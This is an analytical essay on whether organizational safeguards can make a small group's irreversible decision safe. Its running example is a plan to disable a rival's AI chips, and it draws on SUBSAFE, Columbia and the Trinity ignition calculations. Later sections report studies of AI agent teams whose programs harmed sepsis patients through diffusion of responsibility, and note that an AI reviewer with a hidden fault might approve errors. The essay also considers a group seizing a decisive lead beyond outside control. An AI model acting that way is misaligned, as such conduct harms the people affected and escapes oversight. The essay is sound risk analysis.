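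The Berkeley group also knew little about how the organizations it studied had become safe, so it couldn't easily separate useful habits from those that no longer served a purpose. Roberts retells a story, probably invented, about an army officer who asked why one member of a gun crew stood aside with a clenched fist whenever the gun fired. A veteran of the First World War recognized that the man was standing as if to hold the horses, which the crew no longer had.

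The researchers studied parts of organizations, but a company can run one part carefully and another badly. In 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, and killed eight people. In 2018 a PG&E power line started a fire that killed 85.

Good habits can also lapse quickly. In February 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese training ship and sank it, killing nine people. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2003) notes that a sonar operator and another technician had not questioned their captain, although their jobs required them to. It describes the submarine as going from high to low reliability within hours. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because no accident can be evidence against the theory if an organization stops counting as highly reliable when it has one.

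### Why Perrow expected accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow reached a much gloomier view by studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He called a system interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see at the time, and tightly coupled if one event leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. He argued that a complex system will sooner or later produce a combination of small faults that its operators misread, and that tight coupling lets the trouble spread before they understand it. He called the result a normal accident because it follows from the design of the system, however careful the operators are, not because it happens often.

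At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Other readings suggested that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

Perrow doubted that better management could solve this. People facing a complex problem need freedom to improvise, but a tightly coupled system needs central control and drilled responses. He thought no organization could provide both. The Berkeley researchers' best reply is that aircraft carriers seem to provide both, by shifting authority to the deck crew when events speed up.

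The chip plan looks bad on both of Perrow's measures. Nobody has a full list of what depends on the chips, and five people could not keep up with the consequences of disabling them all at once.

### Safety devices that nearly caused a war

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near-accidents, even though this should have been a good case for the optimists, since there had never been an accidental nuclear detonation. Devices meant to improve safety had helped to cause several of the near-accidents.

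On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases, but at Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off instead. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

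In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed a few miles from Thule air base in Greenland. Its crew had been watching the base's missile-warning radar so that, if the radar stopped working, they could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked. If the bomber had hit the base, it could have disabled the radar and killed the observers at the same time, which would have looked very much like an attack.

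Perrow and Sagan both warn that each added safeguard is another thing that can go wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plant has a 1% chance each year of a fault that leads to disaster unless a safety device stops it. Each device misses the fault 10% of the time and has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster itself. One device cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.2%. A second device, even if it fails independently of the first, raises the risk slightly, to 0.21%, and a third raises it to about 0.3%. A group could therefore make itself less safe by adding precautions that would each be worthwhile alone.

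Sagan also thought that the military learned too little from its mistakes. Officers had career reasons to leave errors out of reports or blame them on a junior operator, and secrecy kept the reports they did write from other commands that ran similar risks. On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba toward Florida because they had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. In November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack again appeared on live warning screens. A controlling group would probably find it even harder to learn from other groups' near-accidents, since those groups would have kept them secret.

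Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that this record can be read as proof of luck or of good defences. Something stopped each of these errors, even if it was only an officer in a car.

### What both camps overlook

Leveson, an engineer who also co-wrote the study of independently written programs, thinks the two camps have not addressed each other's arguments. If Perrow were right about which industries are complex and tightly coupled, commercial aviation should have a worse safety record than mining, but its record is much better. Perrow had conceded that he might have judged some systems' complexity and coupling partly by how often they failed, which would make his argument circular.

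The Berkeley cases don't refute Perrow either, because according to Leveson and colleagues the systems studied are not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which gives them time to correct mistakes. Operators of these systems also understand the technology almost completely, and it changes slowly. In peacetime a carrier loses little by canceling flights in bad weather, so safety rarely conflicts with the captain's other goals. A controlling group with a new kind of AI and a rival close behind would have none of these advantages.

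Leveson and colleagues add that reliability and safety are different properties. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part worked as specified. Its legs jolted as they unfolded, the software registered the jolt as a landing, and it shut off the engines above the surface. Backup parts protect against random breakdowns but not against a mistake in the design. Similarly, each member of a controlling group could do their job perfectly and the group could still carry out a plan whose parts didn't fit together. Leveson and colleagues would rather remove a hazard than add another guard against it.

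For a small controlling group, the most useful observation from research on high-reliability organizations is that a junior sailor on an aircraft carrier can call off a landing. This works because the jet can go round again and the sky near a carrier is mostly empty. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly into the path of another plane. Letting anyone stop an operation is safe only if stopping is safe, and people who think waiting would be fatal don't believe it is.

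### Three offices that can each say no

The Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, began after the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy's best guess, given in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), is that a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, spray shut down the reactor, and ice blocked the air system that should have brought the submarine up. During the submarine's last overhaul, the shipyard had tested 145 of about 3,000 such joints, on condition that the tests didn't delay the ship. Fourteen per cent of those tested were substandard, which suggests that the submarine had more than 400 bad joints.

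SUBSAFE divides authority among three offices within one naval command. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule. A technical authority sets the safety requirements and decides whether anyone may depart from them. A safety office audits the work. Before a submarine goes to sea, the programme manager presents the evidence with the other two present, and any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. Only records, such as test results and signed forms, count as evidence, however good the work was.

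Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, killing 454 people, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Since then it has lost only the USS Scorpion at sea, in 1968, and NAVSEA's *USS Thresher* (2023) notes that the Scorpion was not SUBSAFE certified. The comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because many of the earlier losses involved primitive boats. But even between 1945 and 1963 the Navy lost three submarines, and at that rate it would have lost about nine more in the 55 years after the Scorpion.

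SUBSAFE doesn't explain all of that difference. A battery fire and a collision sank two of those three submarines, and the programme covers only keeping water out and recovering from flooding. Better evidence for the programme comes from January 2005, when the USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at full speed. One sailor died, but the pressure hull held and the submarine surfaced. The programme probably works partly because its purpose is narrow enough for everyone to agree on. That narrow purpose also meant that preventing the Greeneville's collision was left to other safeguards.

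Reviews in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people complacent even in this programme, and that they were starting to treat requirements as goals. Records can also be false. For 32 years the head of metallurgy at a foundry in Washington State faked test results for steel used in submarine hulls, until a laboratory employee noticed altered cards in 2017, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). The faked results covered about half of the foundry's castings for the Navy and affected 30 submarines. Auditors who checked only that the paperwork was complete would not have detected the fraud.

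A controlling group could copy this division of authority fairly easily. One member could set the abort criteria and be the only one able to waive them, but have no say over the timetable. Before Challenger, NASA's booster manager had both responsibilities. The other four members could still replace a colleague who refused a waiver, so the arrangement would protect the group better when members were careless than when they were all determined to go ahead.

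### Safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme

On 16 January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Columbia broke up on its return two weeks later, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's organization had contributed as much to the accident as the foam had.

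The shuttle programme decided how much safety work to buy from NASA's centres, so NASA's safety staff depended for money on the programme they were judging. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters, and was therefore supposed to independently assess his own activities. The programme manager had a safety staff of one. In committee, safety officials could either approve what the engineers had done or argue against people who nearly always had more information.

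NASA had received these criticisms before. The Challenger commission called for an independent safety office in 1986, and NASA created one at headquarters without giving it direct authority or control of funding. Government auditors repeated the criticism in 1990, as did an expert team in 1999. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed for a launch. When the investigation began, NASA officials told the board that any employee could halt an operation at the first sign of a problem. The board found that the programme did not work this way.

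While Columbia was in orbit, engineers made three requests for pictures of the damaged wing, and managers dismissed them all. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, asked whether NASA could "beg" another agency for help. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board explains why the managers were hard to persuade. One flight earlier, many of the same people had taken part in the programme's most rigorous review, which accepted foam strikes as a tolerable risk. The chair of the mission management team, Linda Ham, was also due to help manage the next launch, which NASA would have to delay if foam turned out to be dangerous. Ham said there was not much anyone could do about the damage, although nobody had studied what a rescue would require.

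The board contrasted NASA with SUBSAFE and with the Navy's nuclear reactor programme, which had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. Leaders of the reactor programme told managers to examine a question critically themselves when nobody offered a minority opinion. Since 1996 the programme had also taught more than 5,000 of its people the lessons of Challenger, while NASA did not use its own accidents to train new engineers.

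These comparisons have the same weakness as the Berkeley studies, because the board chose its models for their success. NASA's own history is stronger evidence. Outsiders identified the fault years before it contributed to a second disaster. The board doubted that vigilance alone would last, so it wanted an independent technical authority to control requirements and waivers. The aviation journalist Warwick quotes its finding that renewed vigilance could not keep the shuttle safe for "more than a few years".

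NASA set up an independent engineering and safety centre in 2003, and the shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew before it retired in 2011. This record is weaker evidence for the reforms than it seems, because 22 safe flights in a row would have had about a two-in-three chance even if the risk had stayed at its earlier level of two losses in 113 flights.

### Comparisons with a control group

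The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit with no stake in cost or schedule that independently checks Air Force launches from design to lift-off. Those launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. Independent checking may explain much of the gap, but the Air Force may also have bought better-proven rockets.

The best-known attempt to teach some of these habits was in aviation. In December 1978 a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, worrying about the landing gear, while his crew mentioned the falling fuel level but did not insist. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Airlines then began training junior crew to speak up and captains to listen, an approach that became known as crew resource management. A 2008 meta-analysis by Paul O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 evaluations and found large improvements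 in attitudes and behaviour. It could not establish whether the training reduced accidents, which are too rare for most studies to measure.

Patients die in hospital often enough for researchers to compare death rates. In 2010 Julia Neily and colleagues reported that surgical deaths had fallen by 18% at 74 American veterans' hospitals whose staff had received similar training, and by 7% at 34 hospitals still waiting for it. But the trained hospitals had started with more deaths, about 17 per 1,000 operations compared with 15, and both groups finished at about 14, so some of the larger fall could be a return to the average. In 2007 Peter Nielsen and colleagues published a randomized trial of such training in the maternity wards of 15 hospitals, which found no significant reduction in harm to mothers and babies.

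The training seems to change how people behave, and may save lives in some settings. This is useful to a controlling group because it suggests people can learn to raise and hear objections. But this evidence doesn't show that they will make better decisions about whether to operate at all, since the training mostly concerns how a team carries out a task it has already accepted.

Many hospitals have adopted whole programmes based on Weick and Sutcliffe's practices. Stephanie Veazie and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the US Department of Veterans Affairs and found that programmes lasting at least two years were associated with fewer serious safety events. However, few of the studies had a comparison group, and hospitals adopted many changes at once. Reported errors are also hard to interpret, because staff who become more attentive to small failures will report more of them.

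### What a controlling group would lack

Reliable organizations repeat the same operations often enough to learn from their mistakes. A carrier's crew may set the braking engines 600 to 1,000 times on a busy day, so even a rare mistake soon appears somewhere in the fleet. Over the decades the Navy has turned such mistakes into procedures, and Rochlin and colleagues describe its manuals as a book of historical errors. Learning this way was destructive, and in 1954 alone American naval aviation lost nearly 800 aircraft in accidents. A controlling group would be attempting something no earlier group had tried, so it would have no such manual. It would also have trouble deferring to expertise, because nobody would have any experience of the act itself.

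The group could rehearse, as flight controllers did before Apollo 11. The five planners could practise sending the shutdown command, coping with lost contact with one another and calling off the operation at the last minute. This would probably expose muddled instructions and missing equipment. But a simulated government reacts as the exercise's designer expects, so a rehearsal can't reveal that the planners have misjudged real governments. Carrier crews, by contrast, train at sea on the ship they will use, with real aircraft.

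The group would get poor feedback even after acting. A wrong setting on an aircraft carrier damages a cable or loses a jet within seconds, but if the group disabled its rival's chips, it might never find out whether the rival had been months or years from disaster, because success would destroy much of the evidence. Members could go on believing they had saved the world when they had only wrecked a harmless laboratory, which would make them more inclined to do something similar again.

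Outsiders also put pressure on reliable organizations to stay reliable. Federal regulators can shut down Diablo Canyon, and the public notices almost at once when air traffic control fails. Rochlin's definition, in a list that Roberts reproduces, includes the requirement that such an organization stay safe in order to keep operating. No one can shut down a controlling group in time, and if it works in secret, nobody outside will notice when its standards slip. NASA's safety staff lost their independence over the years even though the agency had a safety panel created by Congress and went through a long series of outside reviews. A group of five could lose its only safety officer by reassigning that person.

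## Whether the evidence carries over to a single irreversible decision

The five people with the chip plan could adopt all six safeguards and still wonder whether they are justified in relying on them. The argument for relying on them has four premises.

1. The safeguards reduce error where people have tested them.
2. Those settings resemble the decision the group faces.
3. The group will keep to its safeguards under pressure.
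4. The risk that remains is acceptable.

The argument depends on all four premises. If the group is 80% sure of the first, 50% sure of the second given the first, and 60% sure of the third given both, it should be only 24% sure that the safeguards will work as well for it as they did elsewhere. The fourth is partly about values, so evidence alone can't settle it.

### Which results should carry over

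The first premise is true of some safeguards. Groups made better recommendations through structured argument than through consensus, and averaging separate estimates improved accuracy, but Heuer's table of hypotheses did little or nothing to improve it. Many of the experiments measured confidence or counted the risks people named, and neither measure shows that people made better decisions.

Error rates seem to be meaningful even for a decision made once, despite the common objection to the second premise that a single trial has no rate. If a safeguard stops 30% of mistakes across many similar decisions, it has the same 30% chance of stopping a mistake by a group making one such decision. Similarly, a seat belt protects someone in the only crash of their life as well as it protects anyone else in a similar crash. But a group that decides only once loses the chance to discover that its own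 version of the safeguard doesn't work.

Whether the decisions are similar is a harder question, and the answer probably differs between safeguards. Writing down their views before the leader speaks protects members from the leader's influence whether they are discussing a promotion or a sabotage plan. A trial committee's stopping rule depends on a steady supply of comparable results, which the chip planners won't have. So findings about getting people to speak should carry over better than findings about how accurate their judgments are.

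Experiments also lack the fear that would accompany such a decision. People who believe that everyone's life depends on their choice might check their work more carefully than students in an experiment, or they might panic. Researchers cannot ethically test this in a laboratory. The nearest evidence comes from the very few real groups that have considered whether their own action might end the world.

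### Could the first atomic bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few physicists at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller raised the possibility that the bomb's heat would fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. The energy released might heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer was worried enough to travel to Michigan to see Arthur Compton, who was then in charge of the work and was on holiday there.

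Hans Bethe, another physicist at the Berkeley meeting, checked Teller's calculation and soon found assumptions he thought were wrong. At Los Alamos, Teller later had Emil Konopinski study the problem in more detail. They concluded that burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it, so the reaction would die out. The project exploded its first bomb in the Trinity test, in the New Mexico desert, on 16 July 1945. The night before, Enrico Fermi had annoyed the project's commander by offering to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

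Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in report LA-602, dated August 1946, more than a year after the test. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes its main finding, that no self-propagating chain of reactions was likely "whatever the temperature" of the heated air. The three physicists didn't know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so they made deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature they considered.

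The margin was thin at the most dangerous temperature, where the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But the report also argued that no planned bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. It estimated that a fission bomb would have to consume over a million kilograms of material to do so, while the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. The report still called further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

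Bethe also made a separate argument in an article from the 1940s, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists republished in 2020. He compared the air around a bomb with the inside of a star. Even inside the sun, protons and carbon react so slowly that they would take several million years to use up the carbon. Observations of stars support this argument, so a wrong guess about nitrogen would not necessarily undermine it.

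### Compton's three in a million

The best-known number in this story is also the least reliable. It comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 interview with Compton in the magazine *The American Weekly*. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck wrote that Compton had decided to go on only if the calculated chance of disaster was below three in a million. Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* gives Compton's figure as slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller.

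Historians are wary of both versions. No one has found a wartime calculation of such a probability, and Buck's article appeared 14 years after the test. The physicists also compared energy gained with energy lost, which gives a margin of safety rather than the odds of a disaster. Compton or Buck may have confused the two.

The figure resurfaced in 1975, when the physicist H. C. Dudley cited it in the Bulletin, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe replied in print that ignition was impossible, and told Horgan that he had been completely certain before the test. He had sounded more cautious soon after the war, when Time quoted him telling a Senate committee that it "seems extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the air or the sea. He may have been choosing his words for senators, or he may later have remembered being more certain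 than he was.

By the standards of the earlier sections, the physicists did fairly well. Teller, a real doubter, raised the danger, and others repeated the calculation instead of relying on the first answer. He also helped to write the report that rejected his own worry. That counts in the report's favour, although he badly wanted to build a hydrogen bomb and so had a reason to hope that the air was safe. But everyone who checked the calculation belonged to the project, and the fullest written version came too late to affect the test.

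The fact that the atmosphere did not ignite is weaker evidence of how good these checks were than it seems, because if it had ignited, nobody would be left to study the failure.

### Castle Bravo

Nine years later, physicists from the same laboratory got a similar calculation badly wrong. The designers of the Castle Bravo test, held at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, expected a yield of about 6 megatons, or at most 8, but the actual yield was 15.

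The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had expected neutrons to turn only the lithium-6 in the fuel into tritium, which fuses easily. But the fastest neutrons also split lithium-7, which produced more tritium and left a neutron free to cause further reactions. Fallout from the test reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of its crew died.

The successful 1952 test of the first full-scale hydrogen device could not have exposed the mistake about lithium fuel, because that device used liquid deuterium instead.

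The Bravo designers were highly skilled and knew the stakes were high, but their best estimate of the bomb's yield was too low by a factor of 2.5. If LA-602 had underestimated the energy from fusion by the same factor, energy gains would have exceeded losses at the most dangerous temperature. The atmosphere would still have been safe, because no bomb could heat enough air. The physicists of 1945 could therefore have survived an error as large as the one in 1954, because they did not depend on a single argument.

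### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this problem. An expert who calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance has really calculated the chance if the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

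The first term is the calculated risk, slightly reduced. The second is the risk from the argument being wrong. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The second term is then one in a million, so the true risk is about a thousand times the one-in-a-billion figure in the expert's report.

Compton's threshold looks unattainable on this view. If the argument about the atmosphere had a 1% chance of being seriously flawed, and the chance of ignition was 1% if it was, the risk was at least one in ten thousand, over 30 times the reported limit of three in a million. These percentages are invented, but it's hard to see how anyone in 1945 could have justified much lower ones from a single argument.

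The same formula applies to the chip plan. Suppose the planners' engineers calculate a 0.1% chance that disabling the chips will cause a catastrophe. Suppose also that their argument has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe is 5% if no sound argument supports the plan.

| Support for the plan's safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One argument, taken at face value | 0.1% |
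| One argument that may be flawed | 0.59% |
| Two arguments whose flaws are unrelated | 0.15% |
| Two arguments, where a flaw in one means a 50% chance of a flaw in the other | 0.35% |

Refining the first argument would hardly help. Even if the engineers brought their 0.1% down to zero, the risk from a single argument would still be 0.5%. They would do better to look for a second argument that the plan is safe, preferably from people who start from different facts.

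Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. The model may leave something out, as at Castle Bravo. The arithmetic may contain a mistake. A reviewer who repeats the arithmetic will find only the last kind.

Retraction rates give a rough idea of how often such arguments fail. One study estimates that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all papers got the scrutiny that leading journals' papers get. Many flawed papers escape retraction, so the rate of serious error is probably higher. Physics may do better than medicine, but a particle collider on Long Island began running in 2000 with a flawed safety report. The report bounded the risk of destroying the Earth partly by pointing out that natural collisions in space had not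 destroyed the planets and stars we can see. Five years later, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so they would see much the same thing even if such disasters were common. The corrected argument put the risk at a tiny level, but the collider had already been running for years on the basis of the flawed one.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who had studied the Large Hadron Collider put the odds of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that somebody had made a mistake was much larger.

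The formula's weak point is that it needs the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, which is usually a guess. Critics also worry that the formula could rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. This reply works for the pencil but not for the chip planners' plan, which could plausibly cause a disaster in several ways.

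### Keeping to the safeguards under pressure

Trinity is less reassuring about the third premise. Buck quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. But Germany had surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test, so the danger that had started the project no longer existed. Joseph Rotblat had left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany had no real bomb programme, while nearly everyone else stayed. The continuing war with Japan was a new reason to proceed, but no procedure required the group to ask whether it was as good as the old one. An approval that expired when Germany surrendered would have made the group consider this.

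Diplomacy also affected the date. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, and American leaders wanted to know beforehand whether the bomb worked.

By then the physicists regarded ignition as settled, so it isn't fair to say they ignored that warning. They handled fallout, a more ordinary danger, much worse. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) describes a hasty radiation safety effort less than a month before the test, driven mainly by fear of lawsuits. The project did not warn people living nearby. Infant deaths downwind fell steadily between 1940 and 1960, except in 1945, when they rose sharply, especially in the three months after the test. One bad year in a thinly populated area can't prove that fallout was the cause. But when a local health worker raised the alarm in 1947, the weapons programme's experts misrepresented the state's data in their reply.

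A group can therefore carefully study the most dramatic danger and neglect a smaller one that is far more likely to hurt someone. The chip planners might spend weeks on whether their AI could escape control but only an afternoon on hospitals.

### What risk is acceptable when waiting is dangerous

Even a tiny probability of killing everyone is a large expected loss. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who might have been born later. Some people would accept that risk to end a world war, but others would say that a few officials had no right to accept it for everyone else.

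Not acting is also risky. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when a choice can't be avoided, rough probabilities are all anyone has, and that doing nothing is one of the options. It also addresses the worry that a sufficiently terrible prediction could justify anything, even if the prediction is very unlikely to come true. It replies that this worry concerns tiny probabilities, and that the claimed chances of an AI catastrophe are much higher.

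Extra checks can add to that risk. A commenter on Critch's follow-up essay about pivotal acts expects careful AI projects to be slower than careless ones anyway. The commenter fears that unnecessary hurdles would leave the careful projects too little time, so that they either fail to act or cut corners on safety.

The risk from delay can cancel the benefit of further review. Suppose the chip plan carries a 4% risk of catastrophe, and another month of review would remove a quarter of that risk, or one percentage point. If the rival has a 2% chance of finishing its AI during that month, and half of such AIs would be catastrophic, the delay adds one point of risk, so the review has no net benefit. If the plan's risk were 20%, the same review would remove five points while the delay still added only one. The delay can also add much less risk if the group does its checking early, because a review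 finished a year before the rival gets close uses none of the time when delay is dangerous.

The formula for flawed arguments also applies to the danger of waiting. Suppose the planners have an argument that the rival is 90% likely to kill everyone. If the argument has a 30% chance of being badly wrong, in which case the real danger would be 5%, the corrected figure is about 65%. That is still far above the plan's 20% risk of catastrophe, so a group that doubts itself properly may still conclude that it should act. If the chance that the argument is badly wrong were 95%, the danger of waiting would fall to about 9%, and the plan would no longer make sense.

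Most of the checking should therefore go into whichever belief would reverse the decision if it were false. For the chip planners, this is probably their belief about the rival, which rests on one informant.

### AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer could ease some of these difficulties because it works fast and a group can run it on its own machines without telling anyone outside. AI systems now solve long-open problems in mathematics, so they should be very good at finding errors in a technical report like LA-602. It is less clear whether they can judge if a plan is a good idea.

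*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how often AI models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety research proposals is better. On 92 pairs of proposals, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The remaining models did about as well as a coin toss. Fable 5's agreement fell to 48% at a low effort setting, which limits how much it reasons before answering.

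The test has no right answers, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, and the 77% applies to pairs on which one of them was confident and saw a clear difference. A reader of *TASTE* calculated that they had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Still, Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points, so a group that wants an AI to compare two plans should at least ask twice, with the order reversed the second time.

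AI does much better when it can learn from results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems and see the outcome of each. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best human experts with less than half the computing power. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar divide in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones, but mostly failed to choose better questions. An irreversible act gives no results to learn from until it is too late, so deciding whether to take it depends largely on the kind of judgment at which AI is weaker.

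Several AI reviewers may not help much more than one. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, and teams of them also have another problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one managing and eight writing code. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping costs below a limit that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

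With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the same model's team did only 3 points worse. So a group can't assume a team of AIs is safe for one job just because it behaved well on another.

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The best results came from both naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and having the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. Naming a lead alone helped in many cases but not all.

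Srinivasan and colleagues explain much of the gap in the sepsis task by diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The teams tested the finished program less often, and when they noticed that it was harming patients, they were less likely to fix it. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for about 84% of the gap. This explanation held up less well on the news task. All the models came from Anthropic, and the experiment used the single agent's choice as the standard, so it can't show that any of the choices were right.

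For a controlling group, the finding supports giving one reviewer, human or AI, responsibility for the whole plan and the authority to change it. The Navy's submarine programme gives people a similar role. An AI reviewer would need monitoring, particularly if it came from the same family as the AI the group planned to use, because both might have the same hidden fault and the reviewer would then approve the errors it should catch.

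### Who can stop the group

The strongest objection to these safeguards is that a group nobody can stop is only as careful as it chooses to be. It can waive its criteria, replace its safety lead and ignore its outside reviewers. Good procedures may even do harm if they persuade outsiders that real control is unnecessary. On this view, the problem is that five people have the power to disable the world's chips, and careful discussion among them doesn't solve it.

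The two colliders support the objection to some extent. Their safety arguments were public, so Tegmark and Bostrom could find the flaw in one of them without anyone's permission. Opponents could also go to court, which the people of New Mexico could not do in 1945. This was a weak form of control, because in 2008 an American judge dismissed a suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider without deciding whether it was safe.

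The best reply concedes most of this. If someone outside the group can be given the power to stop it, and can use that power in time, that is better than any internal procedure. But whoever holds that power can also make an honest mistake. A court or a committee of ministers deciding on the chip plan would be a few people reading secret evidence in a hurry, and wrongly blocking the plan might be just as final. They would need independent estimates, real dissenters and more than one line of argument for the same reasons the planners do.

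There may also be no outsider to oversee the group, because it could gain a decisive lead before any government has decided who should. It would then have to choose between checking itself and having no checks at all. This is a good reason for the group to adopt the safeguards, but not for it to stay beyond control. While the group can still be overruled, its members could ask a legislature or a court to hold a binding veto over their largest decisions, but once they have the lead they may no longer want to.
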